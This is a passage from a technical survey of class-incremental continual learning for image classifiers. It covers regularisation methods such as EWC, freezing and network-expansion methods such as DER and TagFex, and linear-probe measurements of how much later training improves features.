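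Penalties restrict learning more as tasks accumulate, because each task adds to the importance of the weights. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) notes that EWC keeps a separate quadratic term for each old task, while Synaptic Intelligence and MAS pull towards the most recent weights with a single combined importance. If k earlier tasks each contribute an importance F around the latest weights, a weight moves a / (a + kλF) of the way to the new task's optimum, where a is the curvature of the new task's loss and λ is the penalty strength. With a = λF = 1, that is 50% in the second task, 10% in the tenth and 1% in the hundredth. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar decline for EWC on a network of fixed size, in which the proportion of new information the weights can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

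Growing rigidity can be appropriate. When a = λF, the weight moves 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the distance to each new task's optimum, which leaves it at the mean of all the tasks' optima, as joint training would. The penalty is too rigid when it is stronger than necessary to protect the old tasks. For example, λF = 9a would let the weight move only 10% of the distance to the second task's optimum, when a fair compromise is 50%.

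Using a separate penalty term for each earlier task can also distort the compromise between tasks. After three tasks with equal curvature a and λF = a, the weight is 1/2 of the first task's optimum plus 1/6 of the second's and 1/3 of the third's. The first task counts too much because the second penalty pulls the weight toward its value after the second task, which already reflects the first task's optimum.

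### Why EWC can also protect too little

A diagonal penalty ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old output depends only on the sum of 100 weights, and the old loss is half the squared change in that sum. Raising every weight by 0.1 changes the sum by 10 and raises the old loss by 50, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.5. If half the weights rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the sum and the old loss stay the same, yet the penalty is again 0.5. The diagonal penalty is a hundred times too weak when all the weights move together, and it needlessly restricts changes that leave the sum the same.

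In this example the full Fisher matrix is a single vector multiplied by its own transpose, so storing that vector would be enough. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this approximation for image generators, whose Fisher matrices nearly have this form.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs that their own method underprotects some weights. They trained a network on one Atari game and then added noise to its weights. Noise added only to weights that were irrelevant according to the diagonal Fisher should have had no effect, but it lowered the score as much as noise spread over all weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

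Another weakness is that most programs estimate the Fisher using the correct label of each old image instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions, which gives the "empirical Fisher". If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient for that class's score is p − 1. An image with p = 0.6 therefore contributes (0.4)² = 0.16, while one with p = 0.99 contributes only 0.0001. Drawing labels from the network's predictions would give p(1 − p), or 0.0099, for the second image. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the most common method is even cruder than the empirical Fisher.

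EWC computes importances after training, when the network fits most images well, so nearly all images contribute almost nothing to them. A mislabelled image to which the network assigns a probability of 0.01 contributes about as much as 9,800 images with p = 0.99. A very large penalty strength λ can compensate, but it also makes the weights that serve a few badly fitted images extremely hard to change.

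In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) propose reversing the sign of all class scores when computing the Fisher information. This turns a confident correct prediction into a confident mistake, which produces a large gradient. They also criticise MAS for protecting the weights of classes with very negative scores, which hardly affect the probabilities, and warn that this redundant protection can reduce plasticity.

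The table applies the methods' formulas to an image of class 1 with scores 5, 0 and −5. It shows the factor by which each method multiplies the importance of each class's last-layer weights. The methods use different scales, so only values in the same column can be compared.

| Class | Score | EWC | MAS | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.00004 |
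| 3 | −5 | almost 0 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The reversal restores the importance of the correct class, but here it protects class 3 almost as strongly, as MAS does. Liu and Chang argue that wrong classes still contribute negligibly. This is true when the reversed probability spreads over many classes, but not when one score is far below the rest. They report that their method clearly outperforms EWC, MAS and Synaptic Intelligence in class-incremental tests without exemplars.

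Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to EWC's use of the empirical Fisher. It penalises the first-order change in each old image's loss, which is tiny for a well-fitted image even if later training could still destroy the prediction. Wiest divides each image's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, so that all old images count about equally. This modification alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.00 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Because the gain is in overall accuracy, it does not show whether the network also learned new classes better.

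### Classes that never appear together

Even a perfect estimate of each weight's importance would not prevent inter-task confusion. In *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue that a penalty on weights alone cannot teach a network to separate classes from different tasks. Suppose the first task contains wolves and bicycles, and the second contains foxes and bottles. The fox weights do not exist during the first task, and the second task has no wolf images, so the loss never compares the wolf and fox scores for an image of a wolf.

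They illustrate the argument with four images, each with two features, and a classifier whose old weight vectors stay completely fixed. The table uses the names from the wolf example for their four classes.

| Image | Features | Wolf score | Bicycle score | Fox score | Bottle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bicycle | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fox | (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
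| Bottle | (−3, −2) | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Within each task, the correct class has the higher score, but when all four classes are compared, every image is misclassified. Training on the second task could correct the fox and bottle rows because those images are available, but it provides no information for correcting the other two rows.

The weight vectors (0, −3) for fox and (−3, −2.5) for bottle classify all four images correctly without changing the old weights. The penalty allows this solution but does not steer training toward it, and weakening the penalty would not help.

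Lesort and colleagues point out that shared features make this worse. A network that learns in the second task to recognise foxes by their fur may then label wolves as foxes.

Lesort and colleagues tested EWC and two related methods on three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. When the network knew which task a test image came from, these methods clearly beat fine-tuning. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, they did hardly better than fine-tuning, while replaying 100 stored images per class worked well in both settings. One weakness of the experiment is that it reused penalty strengths chosen in the easier setting for the harder one.

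### What theory says about the best strength

The best penalty strength is easiest to study in linear regression. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) analysed a learner that fits T tasks in turn and penalises changes from its latest weights, with the same strength for every weight. Each task has its own correct weight vector, drawn at random around a common average, and the labels are noisy. They proved that the best fixed strength grows in proportion to T / ln T.

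The one-weight example shows roughly why. Each task is a noisy measurement of the same average, so the learner should take a small step towards each one to limit the effect of noise. The steps must still be large enough to move the weight away from its starting value. If the weight moves a fraction s of the way towards each task's measurement, the noise contributes an error proportional to s, and after T tasks the squared error left over from the starting value is multiplied by about e^(−2sT). Setting s = ln T / (2T) reduces that factor to 1/T. This makes s about 12% for ten tasks and 0.35% for a thousand.

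In simulations by Karpel and colleagues, weak penalties let the learner improve at first but then left it stuck at the noise level, while excessive penalties effectively prevented learning. Small networks trained on handwritten digits followed the same scaling. Going from 10 to 1,000 tasks multiplies T / ln T by about 33, but they recommend multiplying the penalty strength by 100, since unknown constants inside the logarithm can hide its effect.

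When there is no noise and the same weights are correct for every task, the best penalty strength falls to zero. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, reached a different conclusion for a noiseless setting because they studied the worst case instead of the average. If tasks arrive in random order and one weight vector solves them all, using the same strength for every task guarantees an error of order (log k)/k, where k is the number of tasks and the strength grows with log k. Increasing the strength from task to task improves the error to order 1/k, which no method can beat in the worst case.

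*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) showed that stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a penalty. For a fixed number of training steps per task, the best step size shrinks as ln T / T, and the resulting error matches that of the best uniform penalty up to a term of order 1/T. A low learning rate or a short training run therefore also limits parameter change, even in a method with no explicit penalty.

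They also found that a learner has to stay plastic when the correct weights oscillate periodically and it is judged on tasks like the latest one. In that case, the best step size stays above zero however many tasks there are. Class-incremental learning fits neither model exactly, because new classes add outputs and may require features that no earlier task needed. The advice to keep increasing the penalty holds only when all tasks share an average solution that is useful to stay near.

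In the same study, a uniform penalty is optimal only if every weight starts equally far from its correct value. When only a few weights need to change, it can be worse than the best weighted penalty by an arbitrarily large factor. But the best weighted penalty depends on which weights the new task must change, and EWC bases its penalty only on which weights the old task used.

### Choosing the strength for each task

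Most class-incremental experiments use one penalty strength for the whole sequence. In *AdaCL*, Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) searched for a new strength and learning rate before each task after the first, keeping the settings with the lowest loss on held-out images of old and new classes. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, without replay. The last column is the average accuracy just after learning each task, calculated from their two measures. With ten tasks, it equals final accuracy plus 0.9 times the average drop in accuracy on old tasks.

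| | Final accuracy | Average loss on old tasks | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, fixed settings | 15.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 |
| EWC, tuned per task | 21.1 | 13.3 | 33.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting, fixed settings | 21.7 | 48.9 | 65.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting, tuned per task | 29.4 | 22.3 | 49.5 |

Tuning raised EWC's final accuracy by making the network much more rigid. Accuracy on newly learned classes fell by 40 points, although part of that drop probably reflects a weaker bias towards recent classes. Tuning moved EWC to a different compromise between old and new classes, which overall accuracy alone does not show.

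The range of strengths searched mattered even more than the decision to search. When Gok Yildirim and colleagues searched EWC strengths only up to 1,000, it reached 9.2%, well below its result with fixed settings. With a limit of 50,000, it reached 22.4%. Learning without Forgetting rose from 26.7% with a limit of 50 to 28.9% with a limit of 100, the highest they tried, so its best strength may be higher still.

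Unlike the fixed versions, the search that produced these gains needs a small set of old images for validation, though the network does not train on them. The search also changes the learning rate, so the improvement is not due to the penalty strength alone. For two replay methods, tuning changed accuracy by 0.3 points or less, which suggests that stored images make the exact strength much less important.

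Comparing two methods at one fixed strength can therefore reverse their order. With fixed settings, Learning without Forgetting scored below FeTrIL, another method without exemplars, which reached 27.6%. After tuning, Learning without Forgetting scored higher than FeTrIL, but that comparison was also unfair because FeTrIL kept its default settings. If a penalty blocks new learning at one strength, a weaker penalty might preserve most of the old accuracy while interfering much less with new learning. A fairer test varies the strength of every method and compares accuracy on new classes where accuracy on old classes is equal, as Li and Hoiem did for distillation. The number of tasks also has to match, because a strength chosen for ten tasks may be wrong for fifty.

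## What can a network still learn when old parts are frozen and new parts added?

Freezing prevents old weights from changing, whereas a parameter penalty only discourages it. A partly frozen network therefore learns only through the parts that still train, and methods differ greatly in how much they leave trainable. Some freeze the whole feature extractor after the first task and add only classifier entries for new classes. Others freeze just the lower layers. Expansion methods freeze every old extractor and train a new one beside it for each task.

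### Adding only classifier entries

The simplest classifier for a frozen extractor is the nearest-mean rule, which iCaRL also uses. iCaRL has to recompute its class means from exemplars because its features keep changing. With a frozen extractor, the learner can average the features of all of a class's training images once, and the means never need updating. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PASS++* that the result is the same as if the learner had kept every old image. Old classes lose accuracy only because new classes compete with them.

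A class mean doesn't describe how the class's features spread around it. FeCAM therefore also stores a covariance matrix for each class, which records how the features vary together, and measures distance relative to that spread. Suppose the wolf mean is (0, 0) and the fox mean is (3, 3). Both coordinates have variance 1 in both classes, but they are uncorrelated for wolves and have a correlation of 0.8 for foxes. An image at (1.4, 1.4) has a squared distance of 3.92 from the wolf mean and 5.12 from the fox mean, so the nearest-mean rule picks wolf. But foxes have a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal on which the image lies. FeCAM divides the fox distance by this variance to get 2.84, which is less than the wolf distance of 3.92, so it picks fox.

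Another option is to train an ordinary linear classifier and replace the missing old images with pseudo-features, which are invented feature vectors labelled as old classes. PASS++ creates them by adding random noise, scaled to the average spread of features in the first task, to each old class mean. Most of these points fall near the mean, so PASS++ also creates harder ones by mixing 70% of an old class mean with 30% of the nearest feature vector from a new class.

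FeTrIL instead creates pseudo-features for each old class by taking real features from the new class with the most similar mean and shifting them by the difference between the two means. If the old class is bicycle, with mean (−2, 0), and the new class is fox, with mean (2, 1), a fox photograph at (2.5, 0.4) becomes a pseudo-bicycle at (−1.5, −0.6). The pseudo-bicycle has the same offset from the bicycle mean as the fox has from the fox mean, so the method assumes that the features of the two classes are spread around their means in similar ways.

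FeTrIL's extractor is frozen, so the stored class means stay accurate. PASS++ keeps training its extractor, so it needs feature distillation to keep the features close to where they were when it recorded the means.

All of these techniques draw better boundaries in a given feature space, but they can't separate classes that the space merges, like the wolves and foxes that both had the features (2, 0) in the earlier example. Real classes rarely overlap so completely, but training on the first classes favours features that tell those classes apart, so the network may lose differences that matter only for later classes.

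Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by training a ResNet-18 on 40 classes of CIFAR-100, freezing it, and classifying images from all 100 classes by the nearest class mean. They compared ordinary training with training that adds copies of each image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each rotation of a class as a separate class, making 160 classes instead of 40. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

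| Test images and the classes to choose from | Ordinary training | With rotated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Old classes, choosing among the 40 old | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| Old classes, choosing among all 100 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| New classes, choosing among the 60 new | 40.6 | 52.1 |
| New classes, choosing among all 100 | 31.0 | 46.9 |
| All classes | 45.2 | 54.4 |

With ordinary training, the network recognised old classes more than twice as often as new ones. Confusion with old classes lowered accuracy on the new ones by about 10 points, but accuracy was only 40.6% even without that confusion. Most of the shortfall therefore arose among the new classes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because there were more new classes than old ones and any network does better on classes it trained on.

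Rotation raised new-class accuracy by 16 points even though the extractor was frozen in both cases. Much of the damage from freezing therefore depends on how narrow the features are at that point.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the frozen nearest-mean rule on a warm start of 50 classes followed by ten tasks of five classes each. It did well over all the classes seen so far but had quite low accuracy on the new classes of each task. They found the same pattern in SSRE, another method without exemplars, which recognised 44.3% of images from the last five classes, compared with 78.8% for PASS++. The two methods' overall final accuracy differed by only 2.6 points (55.1% and 57.7%). The last five classes make up a twentieth of the test set, so a 34-point gap on them changes overall accuracy by less than two points.

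### Training a new extractor beside the old ones

Progressive Networks, from 2016, gave each task its own network column and froze the earlier columns. Connections at each layer let the new column read what the old ones computed. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, note that most such designs need to know the task of each test image. Their method, Dynamically Expandable Representation, drops that requirement by joining the columns only at the end. For an image x in task t, it concatenates the outputs of all the extractors into one long vector:

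u = [F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_t(x)]

A single classifier over all classes seen so far takes this vector as input. If each extractor is a ResNet-18, it contributes 512 features, so after ten tasks an image has 5,120 features, and a classifier for 100 classes has 512,000 weights.

DER trains on the new images together with the exemplars, using two classification losses. The main loss is cross-entropy over all classes seen so far, computed from u. The auxiliary loss uses a separate classifier that reads only the new extractor's output. Its labels are the new classes plus one extra label, "old", which covers every earlier class:

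L = L_main + λ L_aux

The supplementary material for *DER* (2021) sets λ, the weight on the auxiliary loss, to 1 in all experiments, except in the first task, which has no old classes and so no auxiliary loss. Yan and colleagues discard the auxiliary classifier after training.

In the wolf and fox example, the frozen extractor gives both animals the features (2, 0). If a new extractor outputs 3 for foxes and 0 for wolves, the joint features are (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 0), and a classifier can separate the two without changing the old features. But if the new extractor learns to recognise foxes by their fur alone, it may output 3 for wolves too, and their features will still overlap. Training the new extractor on stored wolf photographs labelled "old" directly encourages it to distinguish wolves from foxes.

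This signal weakens as classes accumulate, because a fixed number of exemplars has to represent more and more old classes.

Three things stay plastic in DER:

- every weight of the new extractor, which starts as a copy of the previous one
- the classifier weights that connect new features to old and new classes
- the classifier weights that connect old features to old and new classes

DER keeps the weights of its old extractors and the running statistics of their batch normalisation layers fixed. After training the new extractor, it freezes all the extractors, resets the classifier to random weights and retrains it on a class-balanced subset, which counters the bias towards recent classes. DER can still forget old classes because it relearns their decision boundaries from a few exemplars. It can also become more accurate on them because the new features feed into their scores, and Yan and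 colleagues report such gains.

The DER paper describes the method's difference from EWC in terms of prior beliefs about the weights. EWC uses a Gaussian around the current weights. DER assigns all the probability for the old extractors to their current values and treats every setting of the new extractor as equally likely. This keeps the old extractors fixed while leaving the new one completely free to learn, but it makes the network larger.

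Li, Zhong and colleagues (2021) developed a very similar method at the same time in *Preserving Earlier Knowledge in Continual Learning*. They also froze all earlier extractors, but they added a small trainable layer after each one to map its output into a common space, and they report that this layer improves results. The layer lets the network adjust how it uses old features during each new task, but it cannot recover details that the frozen extractor has discarded.

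### Why sharing frozen layers can help

DER gives every task its own copy of all layers, including the lowest ones, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Kim and Han doubted that all these copies were necessary, because they had compared networks' features layer by layer before and after incremental training and found that even plain fine-tuning, which constrains nothing, changed the lower layers' features little.

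Their variant, partial-DER, freezes the lower layers after the first task, shares them among all tasks and gives each task its own copy of the upper layers. They tested several branching points on ImageNet-1K, starting with 500 classes and adding 100 in each of five steps. A ResNet-18 has four stages of layers. The probe gain in the table is how much the accuracy of Kim and Han's retrained classifier rises from the first stage of training to the last. The last column gives the billions of multiply-accumulate operations (GMACs) for one image.

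| Layers copied for each task | Probe gain (points) | Final accuracy (%) | GMACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DER) | 6.9 | 63.8 | 10.9 |
| Stages 2 to 4 | 7.8 | 64.1 | 8.0 |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 8.0 | 64.4 | 5.9 |
| Stage 4 only | 8.4 | 64.7 | 3.9 |

In each row, more of the network is frozen than in the row above, yet the features improve more, so freezing does not always hurt adaptation. The variant with the fewest trainable weights learned the most useful features and needed about a third of the computation.

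The trend did not continue when Kim and Han froze the entire extractor and added only classifier weights for each task. The probe gain was then zero by construction, and final accuracy was 60.5%. The new tasks evidently needed some trainable layers near the top of the network, but not their own versions of the layers below.

The amount of data probably explains the result. The shared layers learned from about 650,000 images in the first task, while each later task added about 130,000 new images plus exemplars. Retraining the lower layers on these smaller sets may have made them slightly worse. If so, sharing should help less when the first task is small.

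Results are less favourable for MEMO, which uses nearly the same idea of expanding only the deepest layers, on the grounds that the shallow layers of separately trained extractors turn out similar. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In ten equal tasks, MEMO ended at 61.0%, against 67.0% for DER. With 50 classes in the first task and ten in each later one, the gap was larger, at 60.2% against 73.3%. The size of the first task therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two tests also differ in dataset and implementation, so it is unclear how far partial-DER's advantage extends beyond Kim and Han's setting.

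Sharing lower layers saves much more computation than storage. Based on Kim and Han's figures, the last stage of a ResNet-18 accounts for about a quarter of the computation but holds about three quarters of the weights. In the ten-task runs, MEMO's final network had 86.7 million weights, only 22% fewer than DER's 111.7 million.

### What a new branch fails to learn

A new extractor can learn any feature, but its training data reward only some of the useful ones. *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can therefore still confuse classes from different tasks after expansion, and calls this feature collision. For example, if the first task contains red apples and green pears, and the second red berries and green grapes, colour is enough to separate the classes within each task. Both extractors may then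 learn only colour, and a classifier that reads both still can't tell an apple from a berry.

The TagFex paper tested whether DER's extractors duplicate one another by measuring how similarly they arrange the same images. Its measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two arrangements match apart from rotation and scaling, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average was about 0.35 for DER's extractors and about 0.2 for TagFex's. This supports the idea that DER's branches partly duplicate one another, although we would expect some similarity between extractors that all process natural images, and the measure doesn't show that the shared part is useless.

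TagFex trains an additional model alongside the extractors, using self-supervised learning without class labels. The model learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to different photographs, which rewards it for capturing details that the current classification task can ignore. The same model is trained on every task in turn, with an extra loss that requires a small network to predict its old features from its new ones. This is a loose form of distillation because the new features must contain the old information but may contain more, whereas direct feature distillation penalises any addition.

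During each task, an attention layer combines the label-free features with those of the new extractor, and a classifier on the combined features teaches the new extractor through distillation. At test time, TagFex uses only the ordinary extractors, so it is no larger than DER.

| Final accuracy (%) | DER | TagFex |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks of 10 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 10 at a time | 65.3 | 70.3 |
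| ImageNet-100, ten tasks of 10 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 at a time | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, ten tasks of 100 | 58.8 | 61.5 |

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, accuracy was 64.5% without the final transfer into the new extractor, practically the same as DER's. With the transfer but without continual training of the label-free model, it was 65.9%. Most of the gain therefore depended on features accumulated over several tasks. The extra model uses about as much memory during training as 300 ImageNet photographs. With 300 additional exemplars to compensate, DER reached an average incremental accuracy of 77.6% on ImageNet-100, below TagFex's 79.3%.

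Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, think that more diverse features are not enough. If DER pushes each new branch to differ from the old ones, the branch may learn another convenient cue and miss the fine differences between similar classes. For example, distinguishing a woodpecker from a sparrow learned in a different task may require more detailed beak features rather than a new kind of feature.

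They also derive why a branch stops learning once it has found an easy cue. The main loss's gradient with respect to the new features is at most proportional to e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the best wrong one. As the margin grows from 2 to 10, this bound shrinks about 3,000-fold. After that, any attribute the current classes don't require gets almost no training, and later tasks cannot restore what the branch missed once it is frozen.

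Their evidence comes partly from CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The more an old species resembled a new one, the more often DER mistook it for a new species. In a more controlled test, they pasted each bird onto forest, grassland or water, with 90% of a species' training images on the same background. At test time DER recognised 57.5% of birds on their usual background and 48.6% on other backgrounds. The birds were identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from reliance on the background.

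The proposed remedy, CPNS, adds a loss based on altered features. For each training image, it moves the new extractor's output slightly towards the stored features of the closest competing class and keeps the frozen features fixed. The loss trains the network to give the right answer from the original features but not from the altered ones. If the small move leaves the answer unchanged, the network evidently doesn't depend much on the new extractor's output, and the loss keeps training it. CPNS applies this loss among the current classes and between old and new classes.

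With CPNS, DER's accuracy on the unusual backgrounds rose from 48.6% to 53.5%, and the gap between backgrounds shrank from 8.9 to 5.7 points. Ordinary final accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.9% on the birds, from 64.4% to 66.5% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and from 58.8% to 60.5% on ImageNet-1K. For the last two, Zhang and colleagues list the same DER baselines as Zheng and colleagues, and TagFex gained more on both. The gains from the two remedies partly add up, since adding CPNS to BitFea, an extension of TagFex, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 70.8%.

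The loss between old and new classes helped only when it started late. Applied alone from the beginning, it lowered DER's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy reached 77.1% when the loss among current classes ran throughout training and the loss between old and new classes was added after 100 of the 170 passes. Early in training, the two losses pulled the new extractor in opposing directions. CPNS lengthened DER's training from 3.2 to 4.1 hours, and its loss between old and new classes needs exemplars.

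Neither remedy changes a branch after it is frozen. Like the rotated images in PASS++, both make each extractor learn more beforehand, which reduces the damage without removing its cause. The results for CPNS also agree with Kim and Han's on sharing layers. On similar ImageNet classes, CPNS made the branches more alike in their shallow layers and less alike in their deep ones.

### Paying for growth only when needed

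DER adds a complete network for each task, so after ten tasks every test image has to pass through ten networks. To limit this growth, Yan and colleagues prune each new extractor. During training, they multiply each channel of each layer by a learned number between 0 and 1, and an extra loss favours small numbers. They then delete the channels whose numbers are near zero, so easy tasks add less to the network than difficult ones. Kim and Han point out that the official code leaves out pruning, and they question whether others could reproduce it.

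Pruning works well in at least one other implementation. Zheng and colleagues applied an existing pruning method to TagFex on CIFAR-100, which cut the average number of weights over the ten stages from 61.6 million to 11.6 million. Final accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 67.3%.

FOSTER expands the network for each new task and then distils the old and new parts into a single network of the original size, so the model does not grow from task to task. This brings back the restrictions of distillation, but they are milder because the teacher has been trained on both the old and the new classes.

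Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called GRACE. It works through three steps for each task:

1. It freezes the existing extractors and trains a provisional one with DER's two losses.
2. It measures how full the most recent unfinished extractor is, using the effective rank of its features, which is roughly the number of independent directions that they occupy.
3. If that number exceeds a threshold, GRACE keeps the provisional extractor and permanently freezes the full one. Otherwise it merges the two by distillation.

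Each merge slightly damages existing knowledge, so the threshold drops after every merge and returns to its starting value after every expansion. The merged extractor starts as a weighted average of the two extractors' weights, which favours the older extractor when it covers many classes or when old classes have few exemplars. In ten tasks on CIFAR-100, GRACE ended at 60.8% accuracy with this starting point and 47.6% without it.

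On CIFAR-100 with 50 initial classes and 25 further tasks of two classes, GRACE used 3.2 million weights, 73% fewer than DER's 12.0 million, and its final accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The next table gives results for ImageNet-100 in ten equal tasks. In the middle columns, every method can store 2,000 exemplars. In the last two, each method gets extra exemplars until its total memory matches DER's.

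| | Weights (millions) | Final accuracy (%) | Exemplars at equal memory | Final accuracy at equal memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 11.2 | 50.5 | 4,671 | 59.4 |
| FOSTER | 11.2 | 60.8 | 4,671 | 61.2 |
| MEMO | 86.7 | 61.0 | 2,664 | 65.1 |
| DER | 111.7 | 67.0 | 2,000 | 67.0 |
| GRACE | 78.2 | 66.8 | 2,890 | 69.2 |

FOSTER scored about six points lower than DER because it keeps a single network. With twenty tasks the gap was 13 points, which suggests that each round of compression loses some performance.

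Comparing methods at equal memory changes the results much more for small images. One CIFAR-100 network takes up as much space as 603 of the dataset's images, compared with 297 for an ImageNet network. In twenty tasks on CIFAR-100, DER ended at 56.9% accuracy with 2,000 exemplars, while a single network that replayed 13,466 stored images, with no distillation or freezing, reached 60.8%. In the same test on ImageNet-100, DER stayed ahead by almost ten points. Whether expansion is the best way to gain plasticity therefore depends on what else the memory could hold.

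Adding only a few parameters per task makes the network grow much less. Some methods based on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, train a short vector called a task token for each group of classes. The token gathers information from the patches and produces features for its classes. Old tokens stay frozen while the large network underneath continues to train, which is nearly the reverse of partial-DER.

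Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRDN*, argue that classification alone trains this shared network poorly, because it favors only features specific to each task's classes. At every task, they also train the network to reconstruct images with three quarters of the patches missing, and this loss changes only the shared part. With distillation to limit forgetting, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks was 77.2%, 3.5 points higher than DyTox, an earlier token method. The reconstruction module is needed only during training.

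Huang and colleagues support their diagnosis with the finding that 90.4% of DyTox's errors confuse classes from different tasks. But errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would give about the same share, 90.9%, because with ten tasks of ten classes, 90 of the 99 possible wrong answers belong to another task. The accuracy gain is better evidence that shared layers can benefit from continued training, at least when the first task has only ten classes and the network starts without pretraining.

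## Do class-incremental models learn new features after the first stage?

A network's final accuracy depends on both its features and its last layer, so a respectable score does not show that the features improved after the first task. Kim and Han measured the features separately for eight training methods. With five of the seven methods designed to prevent forgetting, the features hardly improved.

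Kim and Han used a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K in the B500-5step protocol, which starts with 500 classes and adds 100 more in each of five steps. Each method therefore produced six feature extractors, one per stage. They froze each extractor, including the running statistics of its batch normalisation layers, and trained a new classifier, called a linear probe, on it with the training images of all 1,000 classes. The first extractor was trained on only 500 classes, but its features can partly separate the others too. If the network learned anything useful in the later steps, the probe should do better on the last extractor than on the first.

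The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 1,000-class validation set, except for average incremental accuracy, which covers the classes seen at each stage. Fine-tuning includes replay of the 20 images per old class that the protocol stores. AANet splits parts of the network into a stable and a plastic branch, and here uses LUCIR's loss. AFC is a distillation method that keeps the most important channels stable. Exploit, Kim and Han's own method, freezes the extractor after the first stage.

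| | Probe, first stage | Probe, last stage | Change | Own classifier, final | Own classifier, average incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 | 41.0 | 55.6 |
| SS-IL | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| PODNet | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 | 43.3 | 57.1 |
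| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Exploit | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

With fine-tuning and iCaRL, features separated the 1,000 classes worse after training on all of them in sequence than after training on only the first 500, and most of the decline came in the first step. With LUCIR, SS-IL, PODNet, AANet and AFC, separation changed by one point or less. DER improved it by about two thirds as much as joint training did. Kim and Han found the same patterns when they added the last 500 classes in ten steps of 50.

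The type of loss does not fully explain which methods' scores barely changed. iCaRL and SS-IL both distil class scores, but one lost 7.9 points and the other gained 1.0. They also differ in their classifiers and in how they treat stored images, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

Joint training reached 60.4% on all 1,000 classes with features learned from the first 500, and learning from the other 500 added only about ten points. A method that learns no new features after the first stage therefore loses at most that much in this test, but the loss affects every classifier later trained on its features.

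### Learning a group and losing it again

The probe's overall accuracy can stay the same while its accuracy rises on some classes and falls on others. The first 500 classes make up half of the validation set and each later group a tenth, so a loss of two points on the first group cancels a gain of ten points on a later one. Kim and Han therefore also plotted the probe's accuracy for each group of classes.

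For AFC the curves were almost flat. The network recognised a group about equally well before and after training on it, so it had learned and forgotten almost nothing. LUCIR and AANet were slightly more plastic, and their accuracy on a group peaked just after they trained on it, then fell. Rigidity is only part of the problem for these two methods, because the constraint allowed some new features to form but did not preserve them.

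Joint training produced gains that the constrained methods did not. Accuracy on each group of classes rose sharply when that group entered training and did not fall back. Accuracy on the first 500 classes also kept rising as later classes were added, so keeping the old features fixed limits accuracy on old classes too.

### Comparing features layer by layer

To check whether the features really stayed the same, Kim and Han used centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Zheng and colleagues applied to DER's extractors. Let X be a matrix with one row of features per image from the first network, and Y the same for the second. The table K = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of images, which measures how alike the first network makes them, and L = YYᵀ does this for the second network. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, CKA is

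CKA(X, Y) = Σ K′_ij L′_ij / √(Σ K′_ij² · Σ L′_ij²)

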